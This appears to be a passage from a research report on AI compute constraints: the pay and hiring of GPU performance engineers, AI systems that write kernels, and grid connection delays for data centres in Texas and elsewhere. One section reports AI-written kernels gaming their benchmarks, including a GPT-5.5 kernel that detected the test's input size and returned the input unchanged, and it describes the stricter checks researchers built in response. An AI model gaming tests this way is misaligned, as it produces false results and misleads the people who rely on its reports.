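In January 2026 Anthropic advertised a base salary of $315,000 to $560,000, plus equity, for its *Performance Engineer, GPU* role. By August the range was $280,000 to $850,000. The 52% increase at the top suggests that Anthropic was bidding harder for the most experienced people. It may also have merged several levels of seniority into one advertisement, which would explain why the bottom of the range fell. Pay for its other engineers may have risen just as fast.

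Patel and colleagues write that AMD paid its AI software engineers far less than NVIDIA and the AI developers did, but give no figures. They blame AMD for comparing its pay with that of firms such as Cisco, which do not compete for the same people. Some engineers told them that working at AMD felt like copying features NVIDIA had built two years earlier. AMD had more than $5 billion in cash, so its difficulty in April 2025 came at least partly from its decision not to pay market salaries.

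Moves between employers are weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* reports that Clive Chan left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026, but it is unclear whether he will design chips or optimise software. Stuart Sul, who published academic work on kernels for groups of GPUs in 2025, now leads a kernel team at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Such moves show which skills companies want but do not increase the number of people who have them.

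Many people who describe a shortage have something to gain from it. Lattner runs Modular, which sells software meant to make programs portable between chips. SemiAnalysis sells research on the industry and was itself hiring engineers when it criticised AMD. Hume's article advertises what Claude can do and ends with an invitation to apply. The Harvard notes don't promote a product, but they also assert a shortage of experts without measuring it.

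There are no public figures on how many performance engineers there are, how long their vacancies stay open, how often they change jobs or how much they earn including equity. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether high pay reflects only a rare skill or also a shortage in the stricter sense, in which employers cannot fill posts even at the going rate.

Hume's experience suggests that more people are capable of the work than have the right record for it. Several of his best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and Feinberg calls kernel work a skill that people can pick up. But Anthropic hired only dozens of the 1,000 people who took the test, most of whom presumably thought they had a chance.

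### What a 1% speed-up is worth

At a site with 1 GW of IT power, a 1% speed-up is equivalent to adding 10 MW. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the cost of owning and running such a site at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, so the speed-up is worth about $85 million a year.

Construction costs give a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $30 billion per gigawatt of server power for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. Spreading the first cost over five years and the second over fifteen gives $6.9 billion a year per gigawatt of server power, or about $6 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power. These figures exclude electricity, staff and financing.

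Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives higher values. He put the rental price of computing at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt per year, and Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes a later range from him of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. In August 2026 Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt.

| Basis | Per megawatt per year | Value of 1% on 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
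| Owning and running the site | $8.5 million | $85 million |
| Renting the computing | $10–15 million | $100–150 million |
| Anthropic's revenue at its highest | $50 million | $500 million |

The last row applies only to chips that serve customers, and only if those customers would buy the additional output.

$85 million would pay 100 engineers $850,000 each for a year. Equity makes each engineer more expensive, but even at $5 million each, the same sum would pay for 17. A speed-up of 0.01% on 1 GW, or of 1% on 10 MW, would cover one $850,000 salary. A company with a few hundred GPUs therefore has little reason to compete for the same people.

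A new kernel seldom speeds up a whole fleet by 1%, because it runs on only one kind of chip and accounts for only part of that chip's running time. If a fleet consisted of equal shares of GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, a kernel that accounted for a fifth of the running time on one of them would have to run in 15% less time to speed up the fleet by 1%. Larger gains occur where the existing software leaves more room for improvement. According to Latent Space (2026), Sul's team at Cursor reported 41% more tokens per second from a new kernel. On 1 GW of inference chips, that gain would be worth about $3.5 billion a year at Epoch AI's cost figure.

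### Why developers do not simply hire more

The next engineer adds less than the average one, because the existing team has already made the easiest improvements. Still, a new hire who sped up a 1 GW fleet by only 0.05% would be worth $4.25 million a year, five times the highest advertised salary. Something other than pay must therefore be limiting hiring.

A developer's ability to hire performance engineers is limited partly by the time of the engineers it already has, who must interview applicants and train new colleagues when they could be optimizing code. A test that screens applicants without taking much of the engineers' time is therefore valuable, but AI has made such tests harder to write.

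New engineers also need chips to practise on. Patel and colleagues recommended that AMD give the team behind its communication software exclusive use of at least 1,024 chips. A GB200 cluster of that size draws about 2.1 MW and costs $18 million a year at Epoch AI's rate, as much as 21 engineers at the top of Anthropic's pay range. A developer short of computing has to take those chips from research or customers.

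Larger teams are harder to coordinate. If ten engineers all change the same system, there are 45 pairs who may get in each other's way, and with thirty engineers there are 435. Some work is also hard to divide. Feinberg's team has redesigned its software for distillation (in which a small model learns from a large one) three or four times, and he estimates that one such rewrite takes about four months. Lattner warns of code with so many special cases that nobody understands it once its author has left.

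The short life of kernels is a weaker explanation. A new chip or model can make months of tuning obsolete, as happened to successive versions of FlashAttention. But if five engineers, each paid $850,000 a year, took six months to achieve a 1% gain that lasted only one year, they would cost $2.1 million and bring in $85 million. At frontier scale, short-lived kernels are a reason to hire more engineers, since someone has to keep rewriting them. Lattner points out that the work also multiplies with every model, number format and use. Three chips, four models, two formats, and separate code for training and inference make 48 combinations.

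Some developers may see better uses for their best engineers. Patel and colleagues quote the lead maintainer of OpenAI's kernel language Triton as saying "AGI won't come from 10% faster matrix multiplications" (AGI is AI with general, human-level ability). On a 1 GW site, a 10% speed-up is equivalent to adding 100 MW of power, while a training method that needed half the arithmetic would be equivalent to adding a second site.

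Better tools could reduce the number of engineers a developer needs. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA designed its language cuTile to reach 98% of a chip's attainable speed in a tenth of the usual programming time. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 439* that Meta says an AI system has cut the time it takes to develop new kernels "from weeks to hours". However, the specialist in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* doubts that AI will fully automate the work soon. A developer that expects such tools to keep improving has less reason to build a much larger team now.

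## AlphaEvolve and other AI systems that write kernels

Kernel writing suits automation because a computer can check whether a new version gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. An AI system can therefore write a kernel, test it and try again thousands of times without supervision. If the results were as good as an expert's, an AI developer short of performance engineers could buy computing time instead of hiring more. Google DeepMind announced one such system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025, after using it on the software that trains its Gemini models.

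### How the search works

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a loop that starts with an engineer, who supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns a score. The software then takes an earlier program from a database and puts it into a prompt with a few other programs and their scores. A language model proposes a change, usually a passage of code to remove and its replacement. The software applies the change, runs the new program, and stores promising versions in the database as possible starting points for further changes.

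AlphaEvolve uses two models to write proposals. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of them, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. Each new program is first run on small tests, and only programs that pass move on to tests that need more computing. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions, so it can spend up to 100 hours of computing on testing a single program.

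A search that kept only the fastest program could get stuck, because a slower program with a different structure may have more room for improvement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to preserve variety. The software can let several populations of programs develop separately, or keep good programs of different lengths and complexity.

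The method works only where a machine can calculate the score, which rules out tasks that need manual experiments. It also depends on the evaluation function, because the search favours anything that raises the score.

### One kernel and a whole training run

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel speedup is relative to a version that used rules designed by experts.

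Amdahl's law explains the difference between the two percentages. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its former speed and had taken a share $f$ of the training time, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053$$

The kernel had therefore taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast replacement could not have saved more than that. At Epoch AI's cost figure, the saving would still be worth about $85 million a year on a 1 GW site.

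AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level GPU instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler. Google DeepMind does not report the effect on a whole model's speed. If attention took 20% of the running time, a 32.5% faster kernel would make the model about 5% faster.

The third result is a rule AlphaEvolve discovered for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which VentureBeat calls "stranded resources". The rule reduces this stranded capacity, and by May 2025 it had been recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing for over a year. It does not make any individual program run faster. The 0.7% also covers Google's ordinary computing, so it cannot be added to the 1% for Gemini's training.

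Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This claim matters more than the others for the shortage of engineers. All these figures come from the company that built the system, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests on Gemini.

### Faster than plain PyTorch

Public benchmarks allow outsiders to check such claims on smaller problems. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write faster versions of 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. A new kernel counted as correct if its output matched the original's on five random inputs. On an NVIDIA L40S, the best models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

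PyTorch is harder to beat on a single matrix multiplication, for which it calls a kernel that NVIDIA's experts have tuned, than on a sequence of operations. It normally runs a separate kernel for each operation in a sequence, so a model can gain speed more easily by combining the operations.

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, got much better results from models of the same period by giving them more attempts. Its paper *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench and added 14 based on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. METR's software made 300 attempts at each task with most models, eight at a time, and tended to start new attempts from the fastest code so far. On an H100, OpenAI's o3-mini made the programs 1.81 times as fast on average. Choosing the best result from any model for each task raised the average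 to 2.01, compared with 1.05 for the original KernelBench attempts.

METR spent up to $35 on each task, while the original researchers had spent about $1. The optimisation paid for itself if the program would otherwise have run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A speedup of 1.81 times cuts 27 hours to 15, which saves about $24 at $2 an hour. A small research project could therefore afford custom kernels, although it could not justify paying an engineer thousands of dollars for each one.

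These results do not show that the models could replace kernel engineers at a frontier developer. The starting programs were plain PyTorch, each ran on a single GPU, and none involved training. An output counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the original program's, whereas a developer would also check whether a whole model still trained properly. METR estimated that frontier developers spend about five engineer-years optimising inference for each model design. METR's agents failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new requirements.

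An earlier study, METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, helps explain why extra attempts are so useful. Two models each found a solution to a kernel problem that beat all nine human experts, though most of the agents' solutions to the study's tasks scored close to zero. Extra attempts help because a search needs only one success, provided the test can distinguish it from the failures.

### Kernels that exploit the test

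In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the system stored the kernels it had optimised and combined them in a final stage. Users on X soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code.

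The system had found ways to cheat the evaluation. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company acknowledged this, apologised and promised revised results. It said it had also made the test harder to exploit. The original speed-up figures were therefore unreliable, though some of the kernels may still have been useful.

METR had to discard a suspicious result of its own. The researchers believe the new kernel requested a block of memory without clearing it and received the block where the original program had just stored the correct answer. The kernel could then return that answer without computing anything.

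In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut that looked more deliberate. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

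For inputs of any other size, the kernel did the proper calculation, so testing more sizes would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the sizes fixed and multiplied the input values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They rejected any kernel that failed on the original inputs or any of these versions.

They also corrected the baseline, and this had a larger effect. KernelBench had PyTorch multiply 32-bit numbers on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits. One line of code switches PyTorch to TF32, a less precise format that lets the tensor cores do the work up to eight times as fast. A model could get a large speed-up just by using TF32 in its kernel, although any PyTorch user could have had the same gain by changing the setting.

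On an H200, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules. With the faster baseline and stricter tests, the average was 0.88, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch's. None of the other six models did better. On sequences of operations, the faster baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

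An average of 0.88 understates how useful the kernels would be in practice, because GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks and a developer could keep PyTorch for the rest. METR calculated its average this way, counting every failed attempt as a speed-up of 1, so the two studies' averages are not directly comparable. For example, if one new kernel is twice as fast as the original and another is half as fast, their geometric mean speed-up is 1, but replacing the slow one with the original raises it to 1.41.

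Zhang and colleagues also gave each model only five independent attempts and did not let it run and revise its code. In 16-bit tests, where PyTorch already uses the tensor cores, GPT-5.5's kernels for sequences of operations ran 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. But the comparison did not use PyTorch's compiler, which can combine operations automatically and would often have been harder to beat. 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also needed more memory than PyTorch, which on an inference server could leave less room for users' KV caches and reduce the batch size.

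### Faster than an expert's kernel

Few of these benchmarks measure the effect of replacing tuned kernels with AI-written ones inside a complete model. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *KForge*, using a system from Gimlet Labs, a San Francisco company. One AI agent writes kernels and corrects them until they compile and their outputs match the original's. A second reads measurements of where the chip loses time and recommends one improvement for the next attempt. In the published tests, both agents used Claude Opus 4.6.

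On Intel's Arc B580, a GPU with few hand-tuned kernels, KForge's code ran 37 KernelBench tasks an average of 5.13 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch or its compiler, whichever was faster. Part of the gain came from combining operations, and part from doing the multiplications in 16 bits.

On NVIDIA's B200, the baseline was TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving software, running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Sereda and colleagues replaced three kernels for which NVIDIA publishes the source code. They did not replace several of the most time-consuming kernels, including attention, because these were available only in compiled form. With eight requests at once, two of the new kernels were 13% and 8% faster than NVIDIA's, and the third was 1% slower. The whole model produced 2.12% more tokens per second, averaged over seven runs.

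A 2% gain on a 1 GW site that served only this model would be equivalent to adding about 21 MW. To get repeatable measurements, the researchers had to switch off NVIDIA's automatic choice of kernels and fix the chip's clock speed, so an operator using normal settings might gain more or less.

| Test | Chip | Baseline | Correctness check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | L40S | Ordinary PyTorch | Five random inputs | Faster on fewer than 20% of tasks |
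| METR | H100 | Plain PyTorch programs | Outputs within 0.01 | 1.81–2.01 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | H200 | PyTorch with TF32 | Four versions of the inputs, tolerance of 0.001 | 0.88 times |
| Sereda and colleagues, Intel | Arc B580 | Faster of PyTorch and its compiler | Outputs match | 5.13 times |
| Sereda and colleagues, NVIDIA | B200 | Expert-tuned TensorRT-LLM | Outputs match | 1.02 times for the whole model |
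| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Gemini's training chips | Rules designed by experts | Automatic evaluation | 1.23 times for the kernel, 1.01 for training |

The large speed-ups in the table all come from comparisons with general-purpose software. When experts had already tuned the code, AI made a whole model or training run only 1 or 2% faster.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger number. The company tests each new model by giving Claude code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude can repeatedly rewrite, run and measure the code, and the final version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic does not name the chip or describe the starting code in detail.

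| Who optimised the code | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52 times |
| Skilled human researcher, 4 to 8 hours | about 4 times |

This does not mean that Anthropic's production training became 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the whole gain came from higher utilisation, the starting code used at most 1.9% of the chip's peak speed, because 52 times 1.9% is about 100%. A production run at 40% utilisation could become at most 2.5 times faster this way. Claude may also have reduced the arithmetic or changed the number format in the test, but engineers at a frontier developer will already have made many such improvements to their own code.

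Speeding up the training of a small model also does nothing about failed machines or slow links in a cluster of thousands of chips. The test is more useful for comparing models, because the starting code stayed the same while the average speed-up rose about 17-fold in eleven months. The comparison with people is less clear, because a researcher given several weeks would presumably speed up the code by well over a factor of 4.

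### What is left for performance engineers

AI should help most with work that developers leave undone because they have too few engineers, such as tuning kernels for every combination of chip and model. KForge can use a kernel written for one chip as a guide when writing the equivalent for another. Even a mediocre AI-written kernel is useful if the alternative is slow general-purpose code, as it was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's chips when the model came out.

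Engineers still have to decide what to optimise and write tests that an AI system cannot exploit. Testing a single kernel takes seconds, but some numerical errors appear only after weeks of training on a large cluster. Checking for these errors requires trial runs that use scarce computing, and someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough. Faster code generation can add to this work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

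AI is also taking over some of the debugging that Hume's engineers now spend much of their time on. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little background. Claude found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. This is one example, chosen by the company that sells Claude, but it suggests that AI could eventually do the remaining human tasks.

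Amdahl's law applies to an engineer's week as well as to a model. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing and tuning kernels, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The engineer's total output then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

Even if the writing took no time at all, output could only double until AI also sped up the other half.

Measurements at Anthropic show a similar gap between individual tasks and overall progress. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. AI may still have sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. The gain in kernel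 work could also be larger than the overall gain, because the finding covers all of Anthropic's research, which may also be limited by the computing available for experiments.

Anthropic has early access to its own best models, yet in August 2026 it was still advertising for GPU performance engineers, with a higher maximum salary than in January. This may be because the company is expanding faster than AI can reduce the work per chip. AI has probably eased the shortage of people who can write a routine kernel or adapt one to another chip, but there is little sign yet that it has eased the shortage of engineers who can tell whether a faster kernel is safe to use in a frontier training run.

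## Texas: waiting for a grid connection

Faster kernels help only on chips that already have electricity. A developer that wants another gigawatt usually has to ask a grid operator for it. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is to be built in Texas (Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*), where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. ERCOT's chief executive told the state senate in July that large users were asking for about 474 GW, some 90% of it for data centres (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). The most demand the grid has ever met is 91 GW. Five days after the hearing, the governor ordered a pause, and in late November large data centres still could not get approval to connect.

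### From application to energisation

An electricity user that wants 75 MW or more applies through the local transmission company and must also meet ERCOT's requirements. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, to contribute to the cost of the connection and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas (POWER Magazine, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026).

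Engineers then simulate power flows at peak demand to see which lines and transformers the new load would overload. According to McEntush, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, they remove a transformer from the simulation and then a line or a power plant as well, because the grid has to survive such failures. They also have to plan for data centres that disconnect suddenly. Many sites switch to backup power as soon as voltage dips, and under some conditions ERCOT can safely lose only about 3.2 GW of demand at once. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene will draw 1.2 GW, so a fault that disconnected three sites of that size would exceed the limit.

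Until 2026 ERCOT studied connection requests one at a time. According to ERCOT (2026), each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which engineers then had to repeat. Withdrawals can also invalidate later studies, which may assume upgrades that nobody will now build. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. ERCOT's old rules suited 40 to 50 large loads at a time, but 225 new requests arrived between January and mid-November 2025.

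In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission, the state regulator, allowed ERCOT to study all qualifying projects together. By a preliminary count, about 205 GW qualified for the first round, called Batch Zero. ERCOT's original timetable was:

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Developers submit technical studies and models | 10 July 2026 |
| ERCOT tells developers how it has classified their projects | 7 August 2026 |
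| Joint study begins | by 2 September 2026 |
| ERCOT tells each developer how much power it can have in each year | 9 April 2027 |
| Developers commit money and prove control of their sites | June 2027 |
| ERCOT publishes the final transmission plan | autumn 2027 |
| Years covered by the allocations | 2028 to 2032 |

Transmission companies then have to build the lines and substations that the study identifies as necessary. They must settle the route, acquire land and order equipment. A gigawatt site needs several large transformers to lower the voltage from the transmission lines. Manufacturers build these to order in a limited number of factories, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in 2025. High-voltage switchgear, which isolates a line or transformer when there is a fault, often takes a year or more.

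A developer that ordered its transformers only after getting its study results in April 2027 would therefore receive them around September 2029. Serious developers order earlier and accept the risk of owning transformers they can't use. To check whether a project is real, ERCOT can ask for documents such as purchase orders for slow-to-deliver equipment.

Once the substation is ready, the site still needs ERCOT's approval to energise, or start drawing power. Demand then usually rises in stages, so that the utility can add capacity gradually and the developer can show that it uses what it asked for. McEntush puts the time to fully connect a large data centre at 5 to 10 years. American power plants go through a similar procedure, and those that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from request to operation, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch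 up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Data-centre companies typically ask for power within two years. One reason for the gap is that American electricity demand hardly grew for about 25 years, and utilities lost practice at building.

### How much of the queue is real

The Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, as Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025) reported, and more than doubled again by June 2026. When the queue passed 200 GW, 80 of the projects in it were asking for more than 1 GW each (Henry (2026), in *Large Load Update*). A breakdown by ERCOT (2026) for April shows how few of the requests had got far:

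| Status in April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Studies under review | 93.7 |
| Study requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

ERCOT lacked the material to begin reviewing 72% of the capacity. Even approved sites use less than their allowance. In June, sites approved for 8.9 GW had individual peaks totaling only 4.0 GW (ERCOT, 2026).

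Developers often request power for several sites when they intend to build on one, and many have no customer yet. A long queue encourages more requests, because companies don't know where or when they will get power. Applying is also cheap. The regulator's new rules, in force since October 2026, require a study fee of $100,000 and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. A developer that fails to use its allocation loses a fifth of the deposit, plus whatever the utility has already spent. For a 1 GW site, that fifth is $10 million, less than 0.1% of the construction cost.

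The regulator's chairman said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). An estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield gives a better idea of the actual scale, with 3.4 GW of data centres operating in Texas, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, which cites these figures, is by Life:Powered, a group that favours data centres, but the figures make the boom look much smaller than the queue does.

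Speculative requests still delay the real ones. ERCOT cannot tell which projects will go ahead, and if it plans lines for all of them, households and other businesses may have to pay for lines that nobody uses.

### The governor's pause

Governor Greg Abbott said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development", according to The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026). In June 2026 he told regulators to make data centres pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need. On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and stopped new connections until ERCOT had finished it. The audit covers ownership, tax breaks, electricity, water and effects on neighbours.

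On the same day, ERCOT (2026) announced that it would not send out the Batch Zero classifications due that week and stopped giving final approval to energise. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that the pause in approvals held up 17 large users with a combined demand of about 6.6 GW. They had passed every other ERCOT step, so engineering was no longer what delayed them.

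Under the August order, ERCOT could stop only connections of at least 75 MW, and it had no power over sites that generated all their own electricity or over the parts of Texas outside its grid, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On 21 September Abbott therefore told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Some construction permits went through anyway. The agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system.

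Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium of her own. About two weeks later, the environmental regulator resumed work on permits for data centers, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts (Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

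Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, published in November 2026, reports that ERCOT was still withholding approval for large grid connections. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*, gives the impression that the whole pause had ended. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), but only six of more than 400 had indicated that they would let ERCOT publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the regulator on 17 December.

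The joint study was supposed to take about seven months. If ERCOT starts it straight after the December meeting, the results will come in late July 2027 instead of April. A new moratorium could delay them further. Hinojosa has promised one from 19 January until the legislature, whose session runs to the end of May, passes protections for residents.

Estimates of the delayed capacity differ widely. In August the research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Rystad Energy expects a new permit pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 GW, and one lasting a year longer to delay more than 10 GW. The two firms' estimates cover different pauses. Rystad's estimates are probably the better guide to how much computing Texas would lose, because they count only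 capacity that the firm expects companies to build.

### PJM: too few power plants

PJM, the grid operator for an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, has trouble both connecting new users and securing enough power plants. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The bill for the year starting in June 2025 was $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before, as the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. For the year starting in June 2027, the price reached its cap of $333, and PJM still secured about 6.6 GW less than its reliability target.

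Both demand and supply contributed. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion in auction charges to data centres and proposed a separate auction for them. Works in Progress calls PJM's queue for new power plants the slowest in the country, with many gigawatts of renewable projects waiting five years or more. It says the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of these projects had been connected. The two explanations are compatible because, when supply barely covers demand, a small change in either can move the price a lot.

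High capacity prices do little to discourage data centres. At $333 per megawatt per day, a site with 1 GW of IT power pays roughly $150 million a year in capacity charges, about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of owning and running such a site. Households also pay the higher price, which matters more to them.

Texas has no such auctions. It lets new power plants connect before all grid upgrades are complete if they agree to reduce output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits this policy for much of ERCOT's speed in connecting plants. Elsewhere, most plants prefer to wait for a guaranteed connection because they would otherwise lose the payments for being available. Even so, ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028.

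### Public opposition

On the day Abbott lost, voters across the country voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Arshad, *A 'mismatch in timing'*, 2026). In a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. A July poll cited in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Truth on the Market, 2026) found 74% of Pennsylvania voters against an AI data centre in their community, with agreement across parties. New York suspended new state environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year.

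Electricity bills are one of the main complaints, and the evidence on them is mixed. Arshad cites a study by Cornell University researchers of four American grids, where data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. They also estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices around Dallas and Fort Worth by almost 17%. Life:Powered cites a contrary example, Alabama Power, which plans to cut its customers' bills by $160 million in 2027 and attributes most of the reduction to revenue from large data centres. A large new customer can lower other customers' bills if it pays its share of the fixed costs, but raises them if others have to pay for its lines or compete with it for scarce power.

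According to Rystad Energy, most of the governors elected in November had campaigned on making data centres pay these costs, while fewer had campaigned on stopping construction. Virginia will require companies that sign contracts from January 2027 to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. The maximum is 30 times the Texas deposit and comes to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. A large AI developer could afford that, but a speculator with no customer probably could not, so such rules might shorten the queue for real projects.

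Existing projects are also fairly safe from a change of governor. About half of the capacity planned nationally for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof on. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for those years, a much larger effect than the pauses have.

### Using the grid outside peak hours

Utilities size a grid for a few very hot or very cold hours a year. For half of 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused, according to Works in Progress. A data centre that reduced its demand when supply was tightest could use this spare capacity without waiting for new power plants or, in some places, new lines.

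Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated how much room there is in *Rethinking Load Growth*. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. To each region they added a constant new load $L$ and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below the existing seasonal peak $P$. As a share of the energy the new load could use in a year, this is

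$$r = \frac{\sum_t \max(0,\ D_t + L - P)}{8760\,L}$$

where $D_t$ is the existing demand in hour $t$ and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. They then increased $L$ until $r$ reached a chosen limit.

| Energy given up per year | New load the country could add | Average hours with a reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

At the 0.5% limit, a data centre cuts its energy use by the amount it would consume in 44 hours at full power. Spread over 177 hours, that is an average cut of about 25%. A typical reduction would last about two hours.

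Emerald AI, a start-up whose software adjusts data centres' power use, tested a cut of this size in Phoenix in May 2025. On a cluster of 256 NVIDIA GPUs at an Oracle data centre, the software lowered power use by 25% for three hours during a period of high demand. It slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected the others, and Emerald AI reports that service stayed within the agreed limits. The company was testing its own product, on a cluster that draws less than a megawatt. The software has less choice when a single training run occupies a whole site. Slow GPUs hold up every step of the run, so the operator would have to slow or pause all of it.

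Some Texas sites must already be able to reduce their demand on the grid. If a data centre connects beside an existing power plant and takes most of its output, the rest of the grid loses that supply. In May 2026 the regulator approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant in Freestone County on condition that it can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. It set the same condition for two data centres beside a wind farm in Armstrong County. Thirty minutes should be enough to start backup generators, or to save the state of a training run and stop it. This condition applies only to sites beside power plants that existed before September 2025.

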